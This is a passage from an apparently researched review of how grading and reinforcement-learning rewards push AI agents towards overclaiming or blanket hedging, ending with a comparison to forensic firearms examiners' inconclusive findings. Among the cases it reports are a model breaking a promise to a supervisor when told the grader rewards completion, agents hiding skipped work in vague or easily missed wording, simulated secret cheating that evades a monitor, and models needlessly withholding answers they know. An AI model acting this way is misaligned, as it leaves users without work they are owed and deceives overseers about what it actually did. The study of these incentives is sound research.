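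The models in that study were small and the tasks artificial. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined snapshots of a much larger model, OpenAI's o3, from a training run aimed at capabilities without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other implied that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task.

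A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when they said that it rewards honesty. The figures for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions also widened in another test, where the model could benefit from falsifying a regulatory report. Reinforcement learning evidently made the model more responsive to information about what the grader rewards, and the drop from 24% to 9% suggests that this responsiveness can also increase honesty.

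These experiments make Greenblatt's explanation plausible but don't prove it. None of them varied how strongly a judge favoured confident reports while training a large agent, then measured the agent's reports.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A grader with no bias towards confidence can still discourage an honest "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. A model that always guesses will score higher than one that knows the same things but admits uncertainty.

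Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a fabrication. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

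Right-or-wrong grading directly rewards overclaiming in a work report only if the grader also scores the report's claims. SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks, checks whether an agent's code change passes a set of tests. That encourages an agent to submit a doubtful change instead of giving up, but the closing message doesn't affect the score. An agent whose change fails gets zero whether it writes "Done" or "I could not get this to work".

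Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. The instructions would say to answer only if more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. (At 75% the formula gives 3, although the 2025 paper prints 2.) Some school and university entrance exams have long worked this way. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty in the main benchmarks because developers can ignore a separate honesty test and compete on the others. They want it stated because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty.

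### The break-even point

The same formula gives the point at which a claim becomes worth making. Under the penalty rule, a right assertion scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ (lambda, the size of the penalty), and withholding scores 0. If the chance of being right is q, the average score for asserting is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × λ = q(1 + λ) − λ.

This is above zero only when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the agent should assert anything that is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9, only what is more than 90% likely to be right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits the threshold to Chow (1970).

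In the login example, the transcript establishes six of the ten claims. Suppose the grader gives one point for each "verified" label on those six and subtracts λ for each one on the other four. An agent that calls everything verified scores 6 − 4λ, and an agent that calls everything unverified scores 0, so blanket hedging scores higher than overclaiming when λ exceeds 1.5. An agent that can tell the claims apart labels only the six established claims as verified and scores 6, which is higher than both for any λ above zero.

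Many agents will fall somewhere in between. Suppose that after a long session the agent has only a rough idea of which tests it ran and passed. Out of ten claims, it picks five that it thinks it established, and is right about four. It also established two of the other five. If it reports only the first five as verified, it scores 4 − λ.

| Penalty λ | Everything verified | Everything unverified | Rough sorting | Perfect sorting |
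|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 3 | −6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | −30 | 0 | −5 | 6 |

An agent that can roughly sort its claims stays informative up to a penalty of 4. Above that, it does best by withholding all ten claims, including the six it established. A heavy penalty therefore suppresses established claims mainly when an agent cannot tell which ones they are. An agent that can reread its transcript should often be able to tell, so the trade-off is less severe for work reports than for questions that a model answers from memory.

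However, a grader that misses evidence can push even a capable agent towards blanket hedging. Suppose a grader misses the evidence for one in five of the claims an agent really did verify. With a penalty of 9, an accurate "verified" would earn 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so even an agent with perfect knowledge of its own work would do better to call everything unverified. Yang and colleagues' detector made this type of error when it flagged a file that the installation command had almost certainly created.

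A grader can also reward lucky guesses if it scores each claim by whether it is true rather than whether the agent checked it. Two of the three untested login claims turn out to be true, so an agent that calls all three verified earns 2 − λ, a gain for any penalty λ below 2. To discourage claims of tests that never took place, the grader has to check the transcript.

The threshold describes the policy that would score highest, but training may not find that policy. Che and colleagues show that a model can end up withholding even answers it would get right.

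### Skipping the test

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed set of tests, but agents choose which tests to run. If labelling a claim "unverified" carries no penalty, an agent may have more incentive to use the label than to check the claim. The following calculation illustrates the problem and does not come from a published study.

Suppose the agent loses 0.7 points for testing the phone app, perhaps because the grader deducts points for time. The agent thinks the app has a 60% chance of passing. It earns 1 point for reporting the claim as verified if the app passes, and nothing if it fails. The test is worth 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 points on average, while writing "unverified" is worth 0, so the agent skips the test. More generally, it will skip any test where the deduction is greater than the chance of passing.

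An agent with ten such tests to run would expect to lose a point by running them all. Its best option is to run none and submit report C, which marks every item as unverified. That report would be accurate, so comparing it with the transcript would reveal no errors.

The user might well have thought the phone test worth running, since the app is broken, but the agent earns nothing under the rule for discovering the fault. If an accurate report of a failed test also earned 1 point, the test would be worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 points whatever the result, and the agent would run it.

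Too large a reward for reporting problems can also cause false alarms. Bottman and Oblomkov raised the reward for exposing a bug until an attempt was worth three times as much as answering "correct". Their two code models then flagged most of the buggy programs, but also many correct ones. The share of correct programs they recognised as correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. When an attempt was worth only twice as much, this share barely fell or even rose. A false bug report differs slightly from a needless caveat, but both would waste a reader's time.

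The reward also has to depend on the quality of the work. In the logic-puzzle version, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward for valid attempts with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the same average rate as at the start of training. The share of valid attempts stayed at about 77% with the lottery but rose to 86–87% when the reward depended on validity. They did not let models skip a test that takes effort to run, so no experiment has yet checked the calculation above directly.

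If the agent loses points for failed tests, even tests that take little effort become unattractive. Suppose the agent loses only 0.1 points for running the phone test but another 2 if the app fails. The test is then worth 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.3 points. Greenblatt describes behaviour that would fit this incentive. The models were very reluctant to test whole programs from end to end, and preferred narrow tests that they could be confident of passing. Greenblatt, who is less certain of this observation than of the others in the essay, guesses that failed tests were associated with low rewards in training, but suggests that poor judgement about software may be part of the cause.

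### Omission, vague wording and narrower claims

An agent can also avoid a penalty on false claims without adding caveats, most simply by leaving things out. If the login agent lists only its six passed tests, it scores 6, the same as report B, which also warns the reader about the broken lock.

In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, a score that penalised only explicit false claims would have ranked Grok-4.6 first among the twelve models, although it often failed to disclose gaps in its reviews. The results do not show whether a penalty in training caused these omissions.

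A less obvious method is to disclose the gap where few readers will notice it but a judge looking for a disclosure would find it. Greenblatt found that models sometimes listed unfinished work in a limitations section, but worded it so that the reader couldn't tell the agent had simply skipped part of the task.

Vague wording makes a claim harder to prove false. "I tested the main login flows" is a fair description of seven tests, but many readers will assume that it covers the phone app. Vagueness can be honest when it reflects what the speaker knows. Kalai and colleagues note that a model unsure of a birthday would do better to say "Sometime in autumn" than to invent a date. An agent has less excuse for being vague about its own tests, because the transcript lists exactly which ones it ran.

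An agent can also replace the claim the user cares about with a narrower one that is true. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one operation while others continue, so that users could interrupt it. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but it left the program using the old ones and did not add the interruptions. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. The agent reported this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. That description was accurate but incomplete, and a grader checking the report sentence by sentence could easily have passed it. When Greenblatt asked whether the agent had done the conversion, it said that it had not.

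## Why can training against errors end in a model that withholds everything?

A model can learn to withhold everything because training changes it in small steps, and the first steps may all push it towards withholding. While most of its attempts are wrong, "I don't know" scores better than attempting an answer, and the model can start saying it even on questions it would have got right. The evidence comes from question answering, where the same reward led to sensible abstention in one study and near-total abstention in another.

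Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and a grader scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. In standard GRPO, the size of this adjustment is the gap between an answer's score and the average, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the group's scores. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the group. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which deducts points as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, to keep training from damaging what the model already does well.

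### A reward with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the penalty rule with a penalty of 1, so the break-even point is 50%. They also trained copies with a binary reward, which scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

The three-valued reward worked well. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, answered factual questions from the CRAG benchmark using retrieved documents. Before training, it got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. After training with the three-valued reward, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 24.0%. When trained with the binary reward instead, it got slightly more right (60.3%), but it got 39.5% wrong and almost never abstained.

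The model also abstained in sensible places. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it said "I don't know" 84.5% of the time, while the model trained on the binary reward was wrong on nearly all of them. During training, abstention became rarer in groups with a right answer and more common in groups with only errors and abstentions.

Moderate changes to the reward had moderate effects, with no sign that the model was close to withholding every answer. When Wei and colleagues gave 0.5 points for "I don't know", abstention rose from 24.0% to 33.7% and correct answers fell to 50.5%. When they deducted 0.5 points for it, abstention fell to 15.4% and errors rose to 26.9%.

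### Groups with no right answer in them

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to train the same two models as Wei and colleagues had, Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The main difference was the training data, which was 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real search queries. The table shows the percentage of NaturalQuestions test questions that each model got right, declined or got wrong. KARL is the researchers' own method, designed to preserve right answers.

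| Training | Llama: right | Llama: abstained | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

The three-valued reward cut errors sharply, but both models ended up with fewer right answers than before training. Results with the binary reward show how much more they could have answered, although some of those right answers will have been lucky guesses. In a further test that varied the batch size (the amount of data used for each update), the three-valued reward led Llama to abstain on every question at the smallest size, 64. Learning then stopped because every answer in every group scored 0.

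Gao and colleagues trace the problem to groups that hold only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. In a group of five wrong answers and three abstentions, the average score is −0.625, so each abstention scores 0.625 above average and training makes abstaining more likely. This happens in every such group, whatever the penalty for errors. Right answers don't necessarily reverse the effect. With two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, the average is −0.125, so abstaining still scores slightly above average. Under this scoring, abstention falls below average only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

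Early in training, the groups that affected abstention were most often ones with no right answer. The model therefore learned to abstain before it learned to find more right answers. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

Some of this silence increases the reward. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the mostly silent Qwen scores 11.9 − 5.1 = 6.8 points per hundred questions, while the version trained with KARL scores 26.3 − 24.2 = 2.1. KARL does better on a reliability score from earlier work that gives more weight to right answers when a model abstains often. But a Qwen that abstained mainly when its answer would be wrong would still have answered many of the 37% of questions it got right under the binary reward, and would have scored far higher than either model.

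### Why the anchor lets go

Che and colleagues show mathematically why the anchor may not stop a model from drifting this far from its starting point.

Suppose the model first decides whether to answer a question, and does so with probability p. If answering earns m points on average, the question is worth p × m. Training doesn't adjust p directly. It adjusts the log-odds of answering, v = ln(p/(1 − p)), and a small change in v changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The two forces on v are therefore

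push from the reward = p(1 − p) × m

pull from the anchor = p(1 − p) × β(v₀ − v),

where v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the strength of the anchor. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As the model falls silent, the reward stops teaching it anything and the anchor stops pulling it back.

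The anchor does balance the reward eventually, but only when the model has almost stopped answering. If answering loses 0.3 points on average and β is 0.01, a typical strength, v has to fall by 30 before the two balance. A model that began by answering 88% of questions would then answer about one in a trillion. For the same model, the anchor's penalty for never answering is only β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question. An anchor that measured the drift in the opposite direction would keep the model answering some questions, but standard training doesn't use that version.

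None of this yet explains why a model would stop answering questions it knows. In the analysis by Che and colleagues, that takes three conditions together:

- Answering everything loses points on average.
- The decisions on different questions depend on a shared signal of limited range, so that pushing down the answer rate on one question pushes it down on others.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

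Their main experiment shows how the conditions combine. Four fifths of the training questions were hard, with a 15–35% chance of a right answer, and one fifth were easy, with a chance of at least 90%. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5 points. Answering a hard question with a 25% chance of success loses 3.13 points on average, while answering an easy one with a 95% chance earns 0.73. Answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question across the mixture, so the early updates mostly train the model to answer less. The model would keep answering the easy questions if it learned whether to answer each question separately, but the questions share a signal, so the losses on hard questions make it withhold answers to easy ones too.

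### Progress on the reward curve

Developers usually judge a training run by its average reward, which rises during a collapse. In the example above, a model that answers everything scores about −2.4 and a model that answers nothing scores 0. The best possible score, about 0.15, comes from answering only the easy questions. A model that goes from answering everything to answering nothing therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement. Che and colleagues prove that under their conditions the average reward approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so the reward curve looks normal, steep at first and then flat. A developer would have to plot the answer rate as well to notice the collapse.

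Standard GRPO adds a separate problem because it divides by the spread of scores in each group. Suppose a group of eight has seven abstentions and one wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.125 and the spread is 0.33, so the wrong answer gets a push of −0.875 ÷ 0.33 ≈ −2.6. A penalty of 9 makes both the average and the spread nine times as large, so the push is still −2.6. A lone right answer gets +2.6. So once answers are rare, training discourages an error exactly as strongly as it encourages a right answer, whatever penalty the developer chose.

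This effective penalty of 1 encourages guessing. Under a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but the rescaled scores train it to answer whenever that likelihood is above 50%. While answers are common, the designed penalty still trains the model to withhold answers to questions between those two figures. The two effects balance when about one response per group is an answer, so the group size determines how often the model guesses on such questions, and raising the penalty would not change this.

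### Silence on questions the model knows

Che and colleagues tested their account on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using short trivia questions. They left out the division by the spread so that it could not cause any collapse. The model had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could get the exact probability that it would answer.

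On 500 easy questions held back from training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was no more than 0.00002. The model could still answer correctly, and was right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to respond.

The reward signal on the hard questions caused the collapse. In a control run, the researchers removed that signal and kept everything else the same, including the anchor and the random numbers, and the median stayed at 1.000 throughout. At the end of the collapsed runs, the push from the reward was zero and the pull from the anchor was too small to matter.

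A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version shows that collapse isn't always permanent. Given the option to abstain, it started by answering only about half of the questions it could answer. It collapsed by step 10, and its answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered somewhere between steps 6,300 and 7,900. At the end, the median answer probability was back at 1.0, but the mean was 0.65, so the model was still withholding many answers. The control passed 0.9 within ten steps. A developer with an ordinary training budget might well have stopped training before the recovery.

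These experiments show that the mechanism is real, but not that it is common. Che and colleagues built the mixture of questions to satisfy their first condition, used models from one family, and gave the model an unusually clear choice between answering and refusing. They have not tested refusals in a model's own words.

### Why TruthRL succeeded

Wei and colleagues' success with TruthRL does not contradict these results. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL already used a penalty of 1, so rescaling the scores to an effective penalty of 1 changes nothing. They also suggest that its training questions may not have met the first condition, because documents make questions easier to answer.

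The published figures support the second point. The table lists both studies' runs with the three-valued reward, ordered by each model's score before training (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong).

| Study | Model and questions | Score before training | Right, binary reward | Right, three-valued reward | Abstained, three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen, CRAG with documents | +10.6 | 53.7% | 50.4% | 32.3% |
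| Wei and colleagues | Llama, CRAG with documents | +5.3 | 60.3% | 56.6% | 24.0% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama, CRAG | −4.4 | 42.8% | 38.7% | 45.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama, NaturalQuestions | −16.6 | 56.3% | 34.9% | 53.6% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen, CRAG | −17.4 | 35.3% | 24.9% | 66.4% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen, NaturalQuestions | −21.5 | 37.0% | 11.9% | 83.0% |

A model that knows less should abstain more, so the last column is unsurprising. The gap between the two columns of right answers is more informative. With the three-valued reward, right answers were three or four points lower where the starting score was positive or only slightly negative, and 10 to 25 points lower where it was well below zero. Six runs from two studies with different training data cannot prove that the starting score caused the difference, but the pattern fits the first condition.

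In a third study, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward and kept the questions fixed. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
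| 0.3 | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right without the extra option, so answering everything would have earned it about −0.06 points per question. Its abstention rate jumps when the reward for "I don't know" rises from −0.25 to 0, the range where abstaining starts to earn more than answering everything. Qwen got 67.5% right, so answering everything would have earned it about 0.35 points per question. None of the four rewards for "I don't know" is higher than that, and Qwen never collapsed. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are rough, but a jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise.

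A model's accuracy can also improve during training, which may keep it from withholding everything. Bottman and Oblomkov let a 1.5-billion-parameter model say "I don't know" to grade-school maths problems. It got 70% of its attempts right at the start, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of about 2.3 per wrong answer. With a penalty of about 9, both runs ended with the model answering almost nothing. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering in the one run they tried, even though answering everything would at first have lost about 0.2 points per problem. Bottman and Oblomkov describe such cases as a race in which the model keeps answering if its accuracy passes the break-even point before it stops attempting problems. If it stops first, it has no attempts left to improve. They confirmed this explanation with a control on logic puzzles, but ran no such control for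 the maths problems.

### Delaying the penalty

One remedy is to let the model get better at answering before rewarding it for abstaining. KARL does this in two stages. In the first, half of the training questions use the binary reward, which scores errors and abstentions both as 0. The model then learns nothing from a group that contains only errors and abstentions, which removes the early bias towards abstaining.

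The other half use a reward that depends on the group of answers. If at least one is right, the model evidently can answer the question, so abstaining loses 1 point, the same as an error. If none is right, abstaining gains 1 point. In the second stage, all questions use this reward.

The binary reward alone raised Llama's score on NaturalQuestions from −16.6 to +12.6, which suggests why an exploratory first stage helps. Qwen's score stayed negative under the same treatment, and Qwen also ended with a worse balance of right and wrong answers under KARL. KARL's benefits carried over to new subjects. On biomedical questions, Llama got 55.8% right and 43.9% wrong before training, 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong with KARL, and 39.0% right and 4.0% wrong with the three-valued reward.

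The mix of rewards in the first stage matters a great deal. When Gao and colleagues used only the group-dependent reward, Llama's right answers fell to 36.0%. When they used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues had the same difficulty with maths problems. Granite almost never abstained on them before training, and reinforcement learning left its abstention rate at zero. When they taught it by example to say "I don't know" before reinforcement learning, it abstained on 96% of problems with an abstention reward of 0, and on 98% with small positive rewards. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries, whether that is abstaining or guessing.

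KARL also encourages a model to guess on questions it usually gets wrong, a weakness that its results partly hide. It treats a question as answerable if at least one answer in the group is right. If a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly, a group of eight will include at least one right answer 83% of the time. The model then loses as many points for abstaining as for being wrong. The higher error rates in the table, 16.7% for Llama and 24.2% for Qwen, are consistent with such guessing.

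Bottman and Oblomkov derived a similar schedule from their theory, but they tested it on bluffing in logic puzzles, not on abstention. They first trained a model with a generous reward for valid work, then cut the reward to a level at which bluffing would normally take over. In three runs, the model finished 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for models trained at the lower reward from the start.

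### Adjusting the push towards abstention

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three-valued reward and changes only the push that abstentions receive. It adds 1 − 2s to that push, where s is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. This lowers the push by 1 when every attempt is right, leaves it unchanged when half are right, and raises it by 1 when every attempt is wrong. The other answers keep their scores, which matters because an earlier version that changed the reward itself weakened the signal for rare right answers and lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

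This should discourage needless abstention on easy questions. But it also strengthens the push towards abstention in groups with no right answers, the same groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. Using TIAR to fix collapse would be risky without first testing it where collapse happens.

The published test doesn't settle the matter, because models trained with the ordinary three-valued reward did not collapse either. TIAR had a higher abstention F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than that reward on 17 of 31 question sets. According to the abstract, TIAR had the best scores in five of six categories, but the detailed results show a narrower lead. On Llama, TIAR beat the three-valued reward in four of the six categories, by at most 2.1 points, and beat every other method in only one. The results also come from a single training run per model.

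### Making the model state its confidence

Another repair takes the option of silence away during training. The model has to answer every question and state how confident it is, and the developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a confidence term to the binary reward:

reward = a − (c − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50% confidence the scores are 0.75 and −0.25. The second term is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best on average when it states what it believes.

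The first term is also necessary, because with the second term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. The proof extends to other scoring rules with bounded penalties. It does not extend to the logarithmic score, whose penalty for a confident error has no limit, so a model can earn a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

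Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that each came with several paragraphs, but some of the relevant paragraphs were removed so that many questions lacked the needed evidence. Accuracy was 62.1%, almost the same as the 63.0% under the binary reward. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the binary reward and 0.40 before training.

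The improvement in resolution was smaller. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, where guessing would score 0.5, so withholding its less confident answers would still withhold many right ones. Damani and colleagues also tried a separate classifier that estimated the confidence of a model trained on the binary reward. The classifier did nearly as well on the original questions (0.66) but worse on new ones, where it scored 0.58 against 0.68 for the stated confidence.

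Che and colleagues show why this design should resist collapse. The model produces a confidence for every question, so no shared factor shrinks to zero and stops learning. Low confidence on hard questions may still lower confidence on easy ones for a while, but the score keeps moving each confidence back towards the model's actual chance of being right. They recommend giving correctness more weight than Damani and colleagues do. When the weights are equal, raising the chance of a right answer from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 points on average, so a model that knows almost nothing gets little reward for improving. Doubling the weight on correctness raises the gain to 0.11.

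After training with the doubled weight on the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was confident enough to give about 80% of its answers, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the larger model, the final figures were 98% and 94%. However, the confidence scores came from a small component that read the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would state its confidence accurately in words. Damani and colleagues did train stated confidence, but without an anchor or an option to abstain for comparison. Together, the two studies make a good case for the method on short answers.

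### From short answers to work reports

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on the accuracy of their work reports and then measured both false claims and needless caveats. In the closest one, Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to call programs correct or buggy, but each verdict is a report with only one claim. Yang and colleagues propose testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one over-hedged, but nobody has yet used the method to train an agent.

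*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) simulates a coding agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly or report that a task cannot be solved. When the simulated developer only penalised the cheating it detected, secret cheating spread on the unsolvable tasks while the training monitor kept showing success. When the developer also rewarded correct reports that a task was unsolvable, secret cheating spread at first, but the agent gradually switched to reporting. The developer checked a sample of these reports, so the agent could not collect the reward by giving up on tasks it could have solved. Such spot checks are a plausible defence against blanket hedging, but the simulated agent follows simple learning equations and writes no text.

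Collapse may be less likely in work reports than in trivia because an agent can check its claims against the transcript, and most of them are sound to begin with. If one claim in five is unfaithful, as Yang and colleagues' SWE-chat figures suggest, asserting everything loses points only when the penalty exceeds 4. A penalty of 1 would probably avoid the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, but a penalty of 9 might not.

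But training on one score for each whole report could recreate the abstention trap. In the login example with a penalty of 3, report A (everything verified) scores −6, report B (accurate) scores 6 and report C (everything unverified) scores 0. Suppose an agent writes eight reports, of which five are like A, one is like B and two are like C. The average score is −3. B and C both score above it, so training would make both more likely. It would reinforce B more strongly, but C would keep becoming more likely until reports like B outnumbered reports like A. If the agent never wrote a report like B at the start, training would make only C more likely. Scoring each claim separately would give the agent more precise feedback but require more grading.

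The wording of reports complicates this further. The question-answering studies have one clear way to abstain, but an agent can write "should work", narrow the claim, put a caveat where it is easily missed, or not mention the subject at all. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with three categories suits long answers poorly. Pan and colleagues note that their method does not cover partial answers or requests for more information. Che and colleagues restrict their claims to answers that a program can grade, because a model judge that gave credit for hedged wording would weaken the incentive to state confidence accurately. All these studies also used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the agents in everyday use.

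A compulsory confidence label on each claim looks like the most promising repair to carry over. It stops an agent from withholding claims only if someone else fixes the list of claims in advance, for example by requiring a line in the report for every item in the user's request. An agent that writes its own list could still leave out the phone app or the broken lock, and the missing item would have no label to score.

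## Do human checkers over-hedge when false assurance is punished?

Forensic firearms examiners make few mistakes, but they often decline to give an answer. In some tests they left more than half of the comparisons between different guns undecided. Fear of a false accusation may not explain most of this caution, because a correct answer in those cases would have ruled out a gun.

Firearms examiners typically use a microscope to compare the marks a gun left on bullets and cartridge cases (the metal shells it ejects) at a crime scene with the marks on test shots from a suspect's gun. "Identification" means that the same gun fired both, "elimination" means that it didn't, and "inconclusive" means that the marks aren't enough to tell. A false identification can help convict an innocent person, but many studies of examiners' accuracy don't count an inconclusive as a mistake. In those studies, as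 under the penalty rule, examiners aren't penalized for withholding an answer.

### Error rates from 1% to 66%

*A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) tested 218 volunteer examiners in work done for Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre. Each examiner received 15 sets of four cartridge cases. In each set, three cases came from one pistol, and the examiner compared the fourth with them. The fourth came from the same pistol in five sets and from a different one in ten. All 25 pistols were the same model.

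The FBI and Ames Laboratory later ran a harder test, using guns and steel ammunition chosen to make the comparisons difficult. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteers. Half of the comparisons used bullets and half used cartridge cases.

Both studies treat "inconclusive" as an acceptable answer, so it adds to the total number of answers but never to the errors. The table shows the error rates under that rule and two others.

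| Study and items | Guns | Wrong answers | Inconclusive | Error rate, inconclusive as correct | Error rate, inconclusive left out | Error rate, inconclusive as error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues, cartridge cases | Different | 22 of 2,178 | 735 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | Different | 26 of 2,835 | 1,434 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | Different | 20 of 2,842 | 1,861 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
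| Baldwin and colleagues, cartridge cases | Same | 4 of 1,090 | 11 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | Same | 25 of 1,420 | 339 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 25.6% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | Same | 41 of 1,405 | 288 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23.4% |

The error rate for bullets from different guns ranges from 0.7% to 66.2% depending on the scoring rule, even though the examiners' answers are the same. A court that hears only the 0.7% figure will not learn that the examiners reached the right answer on only a third of those comparisons.

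Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas suggest a fourth rule in a 2020 paper, which is to treat inconclusives as eliminations, according to a summary by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. For the FBI study's bullets, that gives an error rate of 0.7% for different guns and 23.4% for the same gun. The rule makes sense for a reader who acts only on identifications, but it counts an inconclusive on different guns as fully correct, even though a defendant whose gun had no part in the crime would much rather have an elimination.

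### What an inconclusive still tells the reader

Unlike blanket hedging, examiners' use of "inconclusive" clearly depends on the evidence. In the 2014 study, examiners gave this answer in 34% of comparisons of items from different guns and only 1% of comparisons of items from the same gun, so it was a strong sign that the guns differed. It was a weaker sign in the FBI study, where the rates for bullets were 65% for different guns and 20% for the same gun, and the rates for cartridge cases were 51% and 24%.

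The examiners' professional association, AFTE, divides "inconclusive" into three levels, and the FBI study recorded which one each examiner chose. The table gives each level's share of all conclusions.

| Reason for the inconclusive | Cartridge cases, same gun | Cartridge cases, different guns | Bullets, same gun | Bullets, different guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some agreement between the fine marks, but too little for an identification | 12.5% | 6.2% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
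| Marks too few or too poor to show agreement or disagreement | 9.9% | 22.5% | 8.9% | 29.8% |
| Disagreement between the fine marks, but too little for an elimination | 1.5% | 21.9% | 2.6% | 26.2% |

Inconclusive findings based on disagreement were 14 times as common for cartridge cases from different guns as for those from the same gun. For bullets, the ratio was ten. Inconclusive findings based on some agreement were slight evidence of a match for cartridge cases and almost no evidence either way for bullets. A reader who sees only the word "inconclusive" cannot tell which kind of finding it was. Some participants in the 2014 study said their agencies did not let them distinguish between the levels.

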